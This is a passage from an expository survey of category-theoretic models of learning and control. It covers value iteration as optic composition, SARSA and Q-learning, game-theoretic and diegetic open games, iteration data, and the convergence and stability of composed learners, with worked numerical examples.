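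Each repetition of the update puts another copy of the lens in front of V. With two copies, the result combines the actual rewards of two steps with V's estimate of the rest. The chain runs from left to right in time order, but the calculation builds it from the right, so each new lens adds an earlier step.

Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto build this lens from two smaller ones. The first attaches the policy's action to the state and passes values back unchanged. The second is the decision process, which takes a state and an action, moves to the next state, and adds the reward to the value it passes back. Joining the same two lenses in the opposite order gives a lens from state-action pairs to state-action pairs. This lens performs the other classical update, that of a Q-function, where Q(x, a) is the value of taking action a in state x and following the policy afterwards.

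When policies or transitions are random, the lens must be generalized to an optic. The residual stores the state and the action, and the backward pass averages over the possible outcomes. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto therefore use mixed optics, with random processes in the forward direction and functions compatible with averaging in the backward direction.

The choice of category can force changes to the problem. In one savings example, a person with a normally distributed income decides how much to spend now and how much to save at interest. The category used allows only linear functions plus constants and normally distributed noise. A rule that stops the bank balance from falling below zero isn't linear, so the model lets the balance go negative. It instead limits spending in the policy improvement step, which takes place outside the category.

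In 2019, Hedges and Wolfram Barfuss did an early check of whether this kind of model computes correctly. They used open games to program value iteration for a model of the social dilemma over cutting emissions, and compared the program with Barfuss's own Matlab version.

### A linear controller

Let x be how many degrees a room is above its target temperature, and let the heating or cooling system change the temperature by a in each step, so that x' = x + a. The policy is a = −kx, where k is the gain. The cost of each step is x² and the discount factor is 0.9. The aim is now to minimise a cost rather than maximise a reward, but the value improvement rule has the same form.

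The lens for this policy is

forward: x ↦ (1 − k)x

backward: (x, v) ↦ x² + 0.9v

Suppose that the current estimate of the long-run cost is V(x) = px² for some number p. Composing the lens with V gives x² + 0.9p(1 − k)²x², which has the same form with a new number:

p' = 1 + 0.9(1 − k)²p

With k = 0.5, each step halves the gap and the rule is p' = 1 + 0.225p. Starting from p = 0, the estimates are 0, 1, 1.225 and 1.276, and they approach 1.290. The total cost for a room that starts one degree off target is therefore about 1.29, of which 1 comes from the first step.

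With k = 2.2, the system overshoots by more each time. A room that is 1 degree too warm becomes 1.2 degrees too cold, then 1.44 degrees too warm. The rule is now p' = 1 + 1.296p, so the estimates run 0, 1, 2.296, 3.976 and grow without limit. The only solution to p = 1 + 1.296p is about −3.38, which is impossible for a sum of squares.

Both lenses have the same inputs and outputs and compose by the same rule, so composition does not distinguish the good controller from the bad one. Standard convergence proofs use a measure of distance between value functions, and it is an open question whether optics in general can carry such a measure.

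Policy improvement would fix the bad controller immediately. For any positive p, the action that minimises x² + 0.9p(x + a)² is a = −x, which removes the whole gap in one step, so the gain becomes 1 and p falls to 1. Value iteration would make this change after its first round of value improvement, which would avoid the growing costs. But the lens above has a fixed k, so choosing a better one is a separate operation.

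### Learning from samples

Value improvement requires the functions f and U. In reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't know them and has to learn from samples, which are records of what happened when it acted. Many algorithms store a table of estimates Q(s, a), writing s for the state, and change one entry at a time:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + αG

The target G is a new estimate for that entry, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards G. Algorithms of this kind differ mainly in how they calculate G.

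Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto left these algorithms out of their 2022 paper because they could describe Q-learning, one of the best known, only by treating the table as an ordinary function and ignoring the optics. In their 2024 paper, they use lenses at two levels, and the calculation from an inner lens becomes the backward pass of an outer one.

The inner lens takes the sample as a parameter. In the simplest case, an algorithm called SARSA, the sample consists of a state, an action, a reward, the next state and the next action, written (s, a, r, s', a'). The lens is

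forward: send out (s', a')

backward: receive v and return (s, a, r + γv)

Composing this lens with the table sets v to Q(s', a'). The output is (s, a, r + γQ(s', a')), which specifies the entry to change and its target. The 2022 lens produced a whole new value function, but Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto found that composition doesn't directly produce updates to single entries in the same way. The inner lens therefore outputs a proposed change, and a separate rule applies it, as an optimiser applies a gradient.

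The outer lens, which they call the model, has these two passes:

forward: table ↦ policy

backward: (table, sample) ↦ (s, a, G)

A common choice for the forward pass is the ε-greedy policy. It picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate, so every action has some chance of being tried.

The policy goes to the parameter port of another optic, the agent. The agent receives a state from the environment, sends out an action, and gets back the reward and the next state. It returns all four through its parameter port as the sample. An update rule on the left of the model then changes the table, and a construction called the iteration functor repeats the whole process.

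The meaning of "agent" has changed since the 2021 foundations paper. The model now supplies the settings, and the component labelled "agent" only carries out the policy it receives.

### SARSA and Q-learning

Suppose a room is either cold or warm, and the heating can be on or off. The table contains Q(cold, on) = 3, Q(warm, on) = 2 and Q(warm, off) = 5. The agent turns the heating on in the cold room, receives a reward of 1, and the room becomes warm. The ε-greedy policy then chooses at random and leaves the heating on. The discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1.

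SARSA uses the action that the policy actually chose in the warm room. Its target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the entry for (cold, on) falls from 3 to 2.98. Q-learning uses the best action according to the table, whatever the agent does next:

G = r + γ max over a' of Q(s', a')

This gives a target of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the same entry rises to 3.25. SARSA learns the value of the policy, including its occasional random moves, whereas Q-learning estimates the value of always choosing the best action.

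In the diagram for SARSA, the model sends its policy to two copies of the agent, which act at successive steps in the environment. The first copy returns (s, a, r) and the second returns (s', a'). An equivalent diagram has one agent, and the model draws a' from the same policy. In the diagram for Q-learning, there is one agent and its sample ends at s'. The model calculates a' with a second policy, which always chooses the action with the highest estimated value. The agent never carries out this second policy. In these diagrams, SARSA, which is on-policy, copies one policy, while Q-learning, which is off-policy, has two.

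The targets also differ in how many table entries they use. SARSA uses only Q(s', a'), the entry specified by the sample, while Q-learning compares the entries for every action in s'. In the example, raising either Q(warm, on) or Q(warm, off) to 7 would change the Q-learning target, so a lens that looks up only one of them can't calculate it. The blog post *reinforcement learning in cat cyb* (Riu, 2024) calls an operator "linear" if it uses the value function only once. These are the operators that lenses produce. Q-learning still fits into the outer lens, because the backward pass there can be any function of the table and the sample.

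Riu also shows that the Q-learning update is a gradient descent step on one entry of the table. The loss is (Q(s, a) − G)², with G treated as a constant. In the example, the derivative is 2 × (3 − 5.5) = −5. With a step size of half the learning rate, 0.05, the entry rises by 0.25 to 3.25, as before. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network and trains the weights on the same loss, so the lenses used for backpropagation can compute the network's gradient. Researchers call the result a semi-gradient rather than a true gradient, because G also depends on the estimates and the derivative ignores this.

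### Other algorithms in the same scheme

Dynamic programming is given f and U, so its backward pass can calculate new values for every state from stored estimates, without any samples from the agent. Monte Carlo methods run a whole episode and use the sum of its discounted rewards as the target, without using stored estimates. If the rewards are 1, 0 and 2, and γ is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. SARSA and Q-learning combine one observed reward with a stored estimate of the later rewards.

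Actor-critic methods store two sets of weights, one for the actor, a network that produces the policy, and one for the critic, a function that estimates state values. Only the actor appears in the forward pass, because the critic never acts on the environment. The backward pass adjusts the critic using the difference between r + γV(s') and V(s). It also makes the chosen action more likely if its reward was higher than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it was lower. Comparing rewards with this learned baseline makes the actor's updates less noisy.

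| Method | What the model stores | Data from the agent | Stored values in the target or feedback? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic programming | state values | none | yes |
| Monte Carlo | state-action values | a whole episode | no |
| SARSA | state-action values | s, a, r, s', a' | yes |
| Q-learning | state-action values | s, a, r, s' | yes |
| Actor-critic | weights for policy and values | s, a, r, s' | yes |

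Simplifying parts of the diagram gives other standard problems. If there is only one possible action, the task becomes predicting rewards. If actions have no effect on later states, the task becomes a bandit problem, such as choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. In offline learning, the environment supplies recorded data regardless of the agent's action.

Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto seem too generous in regarding this coverage as "strong evidence that this approach is a natural one". The model lens accepts any function from estimates to policies and any function from estimates and samples to changes, so almost any algorithm that stores something, acts on it and revises it will fit. The inner lens is more informative because some updates don't fit it. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto also assume for simplicity that the same actions are available in every state, and they report no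 experiments on how well or how quickly any algorithm learns.

A separate line of research applies category theory to the tasks rather than to the learning algorithms. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2024) uses the categorical properties of Markov decision processes to break complicated robot tasks into manageable ones. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto discussed an approach of this kind in 2022 and thought it could be combined with their own.

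### Why policy improvement is not an optic

The 2022 paper expressed value improvement as composition with an optic but gave policy improvement as a separate formula, leaving open whether it could also be an optic. The 2024 paper concludes that it cannot. Rodríguez Sakamoto's 2025 Strathclyde doctoral thesis, *Categorical Models in Control Theory & Reinforcement Learning*, states this as a proposition with a short proof.

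The reason is easiest to see with ordinary lenses. Policy improvement takes a value function and returns a policy, so the lens would have to go from (X, A) to (X, R). Call its passes g and b. Composing it with V would give the policy

π'(x) = b(x, V(g(x)))

The forward pass maps each x to a single state g(x) without using V, and the backward pass receives the value of only that state. But choosing the best action generally requires the values of all the states that the possible actions lead to.

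Suppose going left from x leads to state L and going right leads to state M, with no immediate reward for either move. Let V(L) = 1. The best action is left if V(M) = 0 and right if V(M) = 2. A lens that looks up only V(L) receives 1 in both cases, so it must return the same action both times and is wrong in one of them. A lens that looks up only V(M) fails in the same way when V(M) stays fixed and V(L) changes.

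The thesis proves the general result with string diagrams, by counting uses of currying, which turns a function of two inputs into a function of one input that returns another function. The diagram for an optic composed with a value function uses currying once, to collect the results for all the states. Policy improvement uses it a second time, to collect the results for all the actions before comparing them, much as a maximising player in a game needs the whole payoff function.

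The negative result qualifies the title *Value Iteration is Optic Composition*. Each round of value iteration composes an optic with the current value function, but the optic depends on a policy that must first be chosen using that value function, and this choice happens outside the chain of compositions. The outer lens of the 2024 paper can include policy improvement in its backward pass, but only because that pass can be any function.

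### Linear-quadratic control

Rodríguez Sakamoto handles value and policy improvement together for linear-quadratic control, a special case that is important to engineers. Here the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic. A standard formula, the Riccati equation, gives the lowest achievable cost and the best action without a search.

The heating example becomes a problem of this type if actions also have a cost, a². Drop the discount for simplicity, and suppose that the cost from the next state onwards is p times its square. The controller has to minimise

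x² + a² + p(x + a)²

The best action is a = −px/(1 + p), and substituting it gives the new coefficient

p' = 1 + p/(1 + p)

The estimates are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.615, approaching 1.618. The gain approaches 0.618. Each round improves both the estimate and the policy.

To express this with categories, Rodríguez Sakamoto represents a stage of the problem as an arrow that leaves the choice of action open. The arrow consists of a space of state-action pairs, a map from each pair to its current state, another to the next state, and a cost for each pair. Composing two stages adds their costs and leaves both actions open.

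The main theorem is that solving the Riccati equation is a functor, so joining two stages and choosing both actions together gives the same lowest cost as working backward one stage at a time. In the example, if the final cost is the square of the last state, working backward raises the cost coefficient from 1 to 1.5 and then to 1.6, and choosing both actions together also gives 1.6. The controller first removes 60% of the gap and then half of what remains, and the five squared terms add up to 1.6x².

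The theorem allows the dynamics to change from stage to stage, which is useful for balancing a pendulum on a moving cart. A linear approximation that works near the upright position is wrong elsewhere, so the controller needs different approximations along the way. The formula also avoids a large search. The pendulum's state has four coordinates, so a grid with 100 values for each would have 100 million points, each needing its own action. But the theorem assumes that every nonzero action has a positive cost, an assumption the first heating example doesn't satisfy.

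Rodríguez Sakamoto explains that this solution isn't a lens or an optic, because an optic's forward pass would need a policy to move the state, and the calculation is meant to find that policy. The thesis also covers the Kalman filter, which estimates a system's state from noisy measurements. Kalman had already shown that the filter and the controller solve the same equation, and the thesis turns this correspondence into a functor between the two kinds of problem. It also proposes software that would let engineers build controllers from parts they have already solved, but doesn't test how such controllers perform.

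## Where goals enter and how the loop is closed

A parametrised optic with open ends has no goal. The two-layer network with weights 3 and 0.5 turns an input of 2 into a prediction of 3. If −2 comes back from the right, the network sends −2 and −12 out of its parameter port, and if +2 comes back, it sends out +2 and +12. Under half the squared error, the first response is correct for a target of 5 and the second for a target of 1, but the network processes both in the same way. To give it a goal, someone has to attach a source of responses at the right-hand end and a rule for using the feedback at the parameter port.

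### States and costates

A costate closes the right-hand end. It is an optic from (Y, Y') to (I, I), where I is the trivial object, which for sets has one member. By the definition of an optic, it consists of two arrows

f : Y → M ⊗ I

f' : M ⊗ I → Y'

Placing I beside M leaves M unchanged, so f goes from Y to M and f' goes from M to Y'. We can slide f into the backward pass, so that the forward pass only stores y and the backward pass applies f and then f'. This leaves the composite k = f ; f', an arrow from Y to Y'. Any arrow from Y to Y' gives a costate in this way, and sliding never changes the composite, so different arrows give different costates. This is why Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto say that "costates in optics are functions", meaning that a costate takes outputs to responses. The derivation never copies y, so it also works for random processes, where the same output can lead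 to different responses.

Attaching a costate k to a lens with passes f and f' gives a function from inputs to feedback:

x ↦ f'(x, k(f(x)))

If k is a market that pays £6 a crate, this function takes the farm's 20 crates to its £50 profit.

A costate at the right-hand end turns forward information into feedback and sends it back. A state, which is an optic from (I, I) to (X, X'), closes the left-hand end. With functions or random processes, a state amounts to a starting value, possibly random, and its backward pass discards the feedback. Repeating the process therefore requires something else at the left-hand end to send the feedback forward again.

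A costate isn't always a goal. For example, a room responds to the boiler's power with a new temperature, but no temperature is better than another until someone sets a target. In the generative adversarial network that Capucci and colleagues describe, both networks learn from the same cost, and the costates at the right-hand end always return 1. This 1 is the derivative of the cost with respect to itself, which people usually omit when writing backpropagation. The generator lowers the cost and the discriminator raises it only because the generator's optimiser uses gradient descent and the discriminator's uses gradient ascent.

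### Where each model puts the goal

In the 2017 version of learners, the goal is inside every component, because Fong and colleagues build the error function and step size into each learner. To train the same network with a different error function, the modeller has to rebuild every learner from the original functions.

Cruttwell and colleagues take the loss out of the layers and make it a single parametrised lens at the end of the network. The prediction enters from the left, the target enters at the parameter port, and the loss leaves on the right. The learning rate is a costate attached to the loss, and therefore a function from losses to rates. Gavranović describes the learning rate as the part that turns the loss "backward".

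In the example, the prediction is 3, the target is 5 and the loss is 2. The learning-rate costate receives the loss and returns 0.01. The loss lens multiplies this by its derivative, −2, and sends −0.02 back to the network, which returns −0.02 and −0.12 as feedback on its weights. In ordinary training the costate returns 0.01 for every loss, so the size of the loss has no effect on the update. For Boolean circuits, the loss is instead a string of bits with a 1 wherever the prediction is wrong, and the learning rate returns this string unchanged.

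The loss lens also returns feedback on the target, 0.02 in this example. An optimiser attached to that port would lower the target from 5 to 4.98, which reduces the loss without improving the network. Cruttwell and colleagues discard this feedback when they describe supervised learning. The network's input, its weights and the target are all parameters of the closed system, and the port the optimiser is attached to determines whether the system learns weights, alters an input such as a picture, or moves the target.

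For players, the goal consists of a payoff costate, which gives the outcome of each combination of moves, and a selection relation on the parameter port, which specifies the choices a player accepts. In control, the goal is divided between the backward pass, which adds the reward for the current step, and the value function, a costate that estimates the rewards still to come. Spivak's systems have a separate potential, such as a loss or an energy.

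| Model | Forward pass | Backward pass | Location of the goal | Rule that changes the parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 learner | prediction | target for the learner before it | error function inside every learner | the learner's update function |
| Network of parametrised lenses | prediction, then loss | rates of change | loss component and learning-rate costate | optimiser on the parameter port |
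| Game with selection relations | moves | payoffs | payoff costate and selection relations | none; the relations only accept or reject strategies |
| Diegetic game | moves | whole payoff functions | payoff costate and players' preferences | players' best replies |
| Dynamic programming | next state | reward plus discounted value | rewards in the backward pass and value function as costate | policy improvement, outside the optic |

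### Bringing the players into the diagram

The table's third row has no rule for changing a strategy. The players' reasoning about alternatives happens when the game theorist tests strategies against the selection relations, not in the arena's two passes.

Capucci borrows the word "diegetic" from the study of narrative for this distinction. Dialogue in a film is diegetic because it happens within the story, while the soundtrack is usually extra-diegetic because the characters can't hear it. Capucci's diegetic open games put the comparison of alternatives into the passes themselves.

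The main change is that the backward pass carries payoff functions instead of payoffs. If a stage of the game is a function f from X to Y, and u gives a payoff for each member of Y, the backward pass returns the function

x ↦ u(f(x))

Suppose a seller can charge 4 or 6, and a buyer's rule is to buy at any price up to 5. If the seller charges 6, there is no sale, and an ordinary backward pass returns a payoff of 0. The diegetic version combines the payoff function with the buyer's rule, so the seller receives a payoff for each possible price, 4 for charging 4 and 0 for charging 6. The buyer's payoff function keeps the price fixed at 6 and assigns a payoff to each buying rule. If the item is worth 5 to the buyer, the payoff is −1 for rules that buy at 6 and 0 for all others.

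The seller's lens on the parameter port receives this payoff function and returns the best reply, 4. Running the closed diagram once therefore gives the best replies to a set of strategies, without a separate test. A price of 4 and this buyer's rule form an equilibrium, because the sale gives the seller 4 and the buyer 1, and neither could do better by changing strategy alone.

In earlier open games, the modeller had to choose a backward pass for every stage, and Capucci notes that it was often so trivial that its purpose was hard to explain. In this construction, the forward pass determines the backward pass, much as a differentiable function determines its reverse derivative. A further component could choose one best reply as the next strategy to try, which would turn the game into a process that runs over time, just as a step size turns a direction of descent into a change of weights.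 Topos Institute's *A dynamic monoidal category for strategic games* (2022) presents a related construction, based on Capucci's work, in which players update their strategies by reasoning about the payoffs they could have had.

The modeller still supplies the payoffs and preferences. Capucci also uses one payoff type for the whole game, which lets every player see everyone else's payoffs. Capucci acknowledges that this is dangerous and conflicts with compositionality, since games with different numbers of players need different payoff types. Capucci suggests a more careful version that would avoid the problem, but uses the simpler one for the explanation.

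The payoff costate can return the payoff function itself, or it can subtract the payoff the player actually received, which gives the gain from each possible change. In the second form, the seller who charged 6 would receive 4 for switching and 0 for staying. Capucci finds this form, which game theorists call regret, more convincing. A maximiser makes the same choice either way, because subtracting the same number from every option doesn't change which is best. A player who accepts any value of at least 2 could behave differently. At a price of 4, where the payoff is 4, this player is satisfied with staying if the costate returns the payoff function, but not if it returns regret, which is 0 for staying.

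### Repeating the process

In a CyberCat Institute post, Hedges adds repetition by turning feedback at the left-hand end or the parameter port into the next input. This takes three pieces of information, which Hedges calls iteration data for (X, X'):

a state space M, for whatever the system needs to remember

an initial state I → M ⊗ X

an iterator M ⊗ X' → M ⊗ X

The initial state supplies the first memory and the first input. After each backward pass, the iterator takes the current memory and the feedback, and returns a new memory and the next input.

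To train the two-layer network, let X contain pairs of weights and X' contain pairs of feedback values. The feedback is a change, so the iterator needs the current weights to subtract it from. M therefore holds a copy of them, and the iterator is

(m, w') ↦ (m − w', m − w')

The rest of the system includes the network, the input 2, the target 5, the loss and the learning rate. Together these form a costate on the parameter port, that is, a function from weights to feedback.

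Training starts with the weights (3, 0.5) in memory and at the network's parameter port. As before, the feedback is (−0.02, −0.12). The iterator subtracts this from the stored weights to get (3.02, 0.62), stores one copy and sends the other to the network. On the second step, the prediction is about 3.74 and the feedback is about (−0.016, −0.076). Subtracting again gives (3.036, 0.696). Repeating this produces an infinite sequence of weights, whether or not it converges.

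Iteration is a functor because an optic from (X, X') to (Y, Y') converts iteration data for the first pair into iteration data for the second. The new iterator runs the optic's backward pass, then the old iterator, then the optic's forward pass. The optic's residual becomes part of the memory.

Gradient descent shows why this is useful. If the loop is cut on the far side of the optimiser, the new pair of weights comes back, so the iterator can pass it on unchanged and the memory M can be trivial. On the network's side, a gradient comes back, and M has to contain the current weights. The functor converts the first description into the second, since the current weights are the optimiser's residual. Both descriptions give the same sequence, and Hedges treats them as the same process, along with any others that come from cutting the loop elsewhere.

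The post also gives a shorter formula for ordinary functions, which omits M and keeps only a first input and a function from X' to X. This formula is wrong for gradient descent. In the post's sample code, moving the optimiser into the iteration data makes every update start from the original weights. The second step would then give about (3.016, 0.576) instead of (3.036, 0.696). Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto's later paper avoids this error by keeping the state space even for ordinary functions.

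Real training uses many examples. Cruttwell and colleagues sketch another way to describe this, treating a whole training step as a function from weights to weights with a training example as its parameter. Composing this function with itself in the Para construction gives a two-step process with two examples as parameters. If the second example has input 1 and target 4, the second step moves the weights to about (3.033, 0.684). A different dataset therefore produces a different path through the same space of weights.

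In reinforcement learning, the environment also needs a memory, such as the current temperature of a room. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto give the environment an initial state, a response to each action and a rule for moving to the next state. The model has its own starting table and update rule, so two memories persist from one step to the next.

### Moving the goal

The location of a goal in the diagram often doesn't affect behaviour. Cruttwell and colleagues show this for the learning rate by moving a negative constant from the costate into the optimiser and getting exactly the same update. A modeller can put the minus sign of gradient descent in the loss, the learning rate or the optimiser, so the "loss" could be something to minimise or maximise, depending on the signs elsewhere.

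A different learning rate can have the same effect as a different loss. Cruttwell and colleagues mention a costate that multiplies the loss by a constant, so that the network takes larger steps when it is further from its goal. With a constant of 0.01 and a loss of 2, the first step is twice as large as it would be at a fixed rate of 0.01, and it changes the weights to (3.04, 0.74). If the loss were replaced by half its square, a fixed rate of 0.01 would produce this same larger step. The two systems also take the same steps from then on, because the derivative of half the squared loss is the loss times its own derivative. Someone who saw only the weights could not tell which loss the modeller had chosen, although both losses are smallest at the same predictions.

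Capucci and colleagues give two descriptions of the single-agent prisoner's dilemma that they call "equivalent but not the same". One adds the two payoffs inside the game and attaches an ordinary maximiser. The other leaves the game unchanged and attaches an agent that prefers a larger total. Mutual cooperation is the only solution under both. In control, a modeller can similarly move a cost between the backward pass and the costate. In the heating problem with a gain of 0.5, the cost is 1.225x² for two steps followed by a value of zero, and also for one step followed by a value of x².

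With some optimisers, moving a constant factor from the costate to the step size changes behaviour. Adam divides its average gradient by a measure of recent gradient sizes, so its first step moves each weight by nearly the same amount whether the feedback is −2 or −12. Multiplying the costate by 100 multiplies every gradient by 100, which leaves training with Adam almost unchanged, but multiplying Adam's step size by 100 makes every step 100 times larger.

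Even so, the equivalent cases show that the diagram represents how the modeller divided the system into parts. Other divisions can predict the same behaviour, so the diagram doesn't single out a system's "real" objective.

A supporter can reply that the framework is meant to make these choices explicit. Cruttwell and colleagues' Python library builds a training step from four separate arguments: the model, the update rule, the loss and the learning rate, so a programmer can replace any one without rewriting the others. Moving the loss into its own component also let Cruttwell and colleagues drop the 2017 theorem's condition on the error function.

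This reply is convincing for people who design systems, since they know which loss they chose and can check what happens when they change it. It is less useful to someone who has only the finished system and wants to infer its goal, because several different diagrams may fit what they observe.

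## Stability, convergence and time

Composing the parts of a learner or a controller determines its next update, but not whether repeated updates will settle down, how quickly, or how far from the right answer they will stop. Two parts that each settle on their own can fail to settle when combined.

### Two weights that converge only separately

Consider a network that multiplies its input by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂. The input and the target are both 1, so

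loss = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

Suppose someone fixes w₂ at 1 and trains w₁ by gradient descent with a step size of 1.5. The gradient is w₁ − 1, so each update multiplies the error in w₁ by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. A weight that starts at 1.4 moves to 0.8, then 1.1, then 0.95, and converges to 1. By symmetry, w₂ also converges if w₁ is fixed at 1.

If both weights start at 1.01 and are trained together, they move to about 0.980, then 1.039, then 0.915. The error changes sign and roughly doubles each time. Training either weight alone would overshoot the target a little, but here the full correction is applied to both at once, so the network overshoots by much more.

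Starting near a different minimum doesn't help. Every pair of weights whose product is 1 is a minimum, and the largest curvature there (the second derivative of the loss in its steepest direction) is w₁² + w₂², which is at least 2 because the product is 1. Near a minimum, each update multiplies the error in the steepest direction by 1 minus the step size times the curvature. The error shrinks only if this multiplier is between −1 and 1, so the step size must be below 2 divided by the curvature, and therefore below 1. With a step size of 1.5, the multiplier is −2 at best, so the weights never settle at a minimum unless an update lands exactly on one.

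The limit on step size shrinks as the chain gets longer. In a chain of ten weights, training one weight with the others held at 1 is stable for any step size below 2, but training all ten together requires a step size below 0.2.

The order of the updates also matters. If w₁ is updated first and w₂ is then updated using the new prediction, each update multiplies the prediction error near (1, 1) by about −0.5. The error falls to about a quarter of its size in each round, so training converges at a step size of 1.5. Optimisers placed side by side on the parameter port instead update both weights from the same prediction, and this joint update is exactly the gradient descent step that the 2017 theorem guarantees.

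### Adversarial networks

Convergence is harder when the components have opposing objectives, as in a generative adversarial network, where the generator is trained by gradient descent and the discriminator by gradient ascent. In 2021, Capucci and colleagues gave what they call the first categorical formalisation of such a network. Their discriminator assigns each sample a cost, which should be low for realistic samples.

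The categorical description of generative adversarial networks uses the Wasserstein GAN but, for simplicity, ignores its limit on how sharply the cost can change between similar samples. Without this limit, a discriminator that can tell real samples from fakes even slightly can keep improving its score by multiplying all its costs by a larger number. Leaving out the limit doesn't affect the explanation of how the parts connect, but training needs the limit in order to settle.

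The diagram of descent and ascent doesn't guarantee convergence, even in a very simple case. Let the loss be xy, with one player lowering it by changing x and the other raising it by changing y. If both are at zero, neither can gain by moving alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. With step size η, simultaneous updates give

x' = x − ηy

y' = y + ηx

Squaring and adding these gives x'² + y'² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²). Each update therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²), so the players spiral outward at any step size, though more slowly when the steps are smaller. At a step size of 0.1, the distance grows by only 0.5% per update, but after 1,000 updates it is about 145 times larger.

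### The missing metric for value iteration

Value iteration converges when rewards are bounded because value improvement brings any two estimates of the value function closer together. It adds the same reward to both and multiplies their predictions for the next state by the discount factor. If the estimates differ by at most 10 at every state and the discount factor is 0.9, they differ by at most 9 after one update and by less than 0.1 after 44.

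An update that shrinks every distance by at least a fixed factor is called a contraction. Repeating it leads to the same fixed point from any starting point, at a known minimum speed. The size of the last update also bounds the remaining error. With a discount factor of 0.9, if the last update changed no value by more than 0.1, every value is within 0.9 of its limit. The argument requires the largest difference to be finite, which is why the same discount factor didn't guarantee convergence for the heating controller with a gain of 2.2, whose costs were unbounded.

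Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto rely on the textbook proof of convergence and ask whether convergence could instead follow from the structure of optics. The textbook proof uses a metric to show that there is a unique fixed point, and an ordering of value functions to show that this point is optimal. They would like to enrich the category of optics with both, so that each set of optics between two objects has its own distances and ordering, and composition respects them. In 2022 they did not know whether this was possible.

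A distance between value functions is easy to define because a value function is a costate, which is just a function. A general optic also has a forward pass. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto suggest either ignoring it when defining a distance or comparing forward passes too, for example with the Kantorovich metric, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

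Backward passes can also amplify differences. Composing two value functions with a lens that doubles every response doubles the distance between them. An enrichment using the largest-difference metric would have to exclude such lenses or allow composition to increase distances.

In *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I*, Ames, Moeller and Tabuada (2025) consider a category of metric spaces whose arrows never increase distances, but reject it as "overly restrictive". Every equilibrium in it is automatically stable, so no theorem is needed to establish stability. They instead let each arrow stretch distances by up to its own fixed factor.

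### Continuous time

Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto call continuous time a "serious challenge", because in their models composition means doing one thing after another, which divides time into steps. Open games have the same difficulty modelling pursuit games, in which both players move continuously.

One tentative solution is to assign a process to every interval of time and require the processes for adjoining intervals to compose into the process for the combined interval. Suppose the gap between a room's temperature and its target shrinks at an hourly rate equal to its current size. Over half an hour the gap falls to about 61% of its original size, and over another half-hour to 61% of that, or about 37%. The exact result for a full hour is the same, so the requirement holds.

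Euler's method, the usual approximation, treats the rate as constant during each step, so two short steps may not give the same result as one long step. One step of an hour reduces the gap to zero, while two steps of half an hour leave 25% of it. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto hope that the continuous-time version of Bellman's equation will emerge as a fixed point of the interval construction, but leave this to future work.

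### Energy-driven systems

Composition can also mean connecting systems in space while time runs continuously in all of them, as in *Organizing Physics with Open Energy-Driven Systems* (Capucci, Lynch and Spivak, 2024). This approach avoids having to divide up time, but it doesn't supply the continuous-time value iteration that Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto wanted.

An open energy-driven system has a state, an output, and an energy that depends on the state and the input. It also has a reaction, which turns the gradient of the energy into motion. In gradient descent, the reaction moves the state straight downhill. In a frictionless mechanical system, it moves the state along a contour of constant energy.

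The adversarial game also fits this form. Its energy is xy, whose gradient is (y, x), and its reaction reverses the sign of the first component. This gives

dx/dt = −y

dy/dt = x

These equations describe motion in a circle, so in continuous time the players neither reach equilibrium nor spiral away from it. The outward spiral comes from taking finite steps.

When two systems are connected, the output of one becomes the input of the other. The combined state is the pair of states, the energies add, and each reaction acts on its own part. The main theorem is that connecting two systems and then deriving their differential equations gives the same result as deriving the equations first and then connecting them. Unlike some other ways of composing physical systems, this one doesn't create algebraic constraints that a computer has to solve.

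The paper doesn't prove a stability theorem, although a simple one follows for gradient descent. If every part's reaction points downhill, so does the combined reaction, and the total energy of a system with no outside input never rises. Likewise, the loss for the two weights falls in continuous time whenever its gradient isn't zero, so the instability came from the step size of 1.5.

The theorem guarantees that the equations match the chosen energy and reaction, but the modeller still has to choose these correctly. In the paper's main example, a pendulum composed with itself is supposed to give a double pendulum, with one rod hanging from the end of the other. The energy formula assumes that each rod has angular speed L/I, its angular momentum divided by its moment of inertia. Suppose the rods are in line and only the first has angular momentum. Both weights then move at the same speed,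 so the kinetic energy is twice that of a single pendulum. The resulting equations give the first rod an angular speed of 2L/I, which contradicts the L/I used to calculate the energy. A correct model needs momenta that account for how the rods affect each other, and the composition rule doesn't provide them.

### One diagram, two equations

Spivak's 2026 paper again uses discrete steps. Its diagrams specify the wiring, a potential (such as an energy or a loss) and a response (formerly called a reaction). A separate component, the integrator, determines what the system stores and how it updates. The configuration integrator stores only positions, while the phase integrator also stores momenta.

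Three particles sit in a row, with springs between neighbours. The potential is half the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring displacements, and the initial displacements are 0, 1 and 0. The configuration integrator gives a discrete heat equation. With a step size of 0.1, the displacements become (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), then (0.17, 0.66, 0.17), and each approaches one third as the displacement spreads along the row. With the same wiring, potential and response, the phase integrator gives a discrete wave equation, in which the middle particle builds up momentum, overshoots and oscillates.

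Spivak proves that each integrator gives a functor, so the behaviour of a large diagram can be assembled from its parts. This holds even when the step size makes the behaviour unstable. With a step size of 1, the heat calculation gives (1, −1, 1), then (−1, 3, −1), and the differences double with every step. A step size below two thirds would prevent this.

The paper proves that, for closed systems with quadratic potentials and constant, symmetric responses, every step of the phase integrator exactly preserves the symplectic pairing. For a single particle, this means that each step preserves areas in the plane of positions and momenta. Each simultaneous update for the loss xy instead multiplies areas by 1 + η².

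Preserving area doesn't ensure stability, however. Suppose y responds to the new value of x instead of the old one:

x' = x − ηy

y' = y + ηx'

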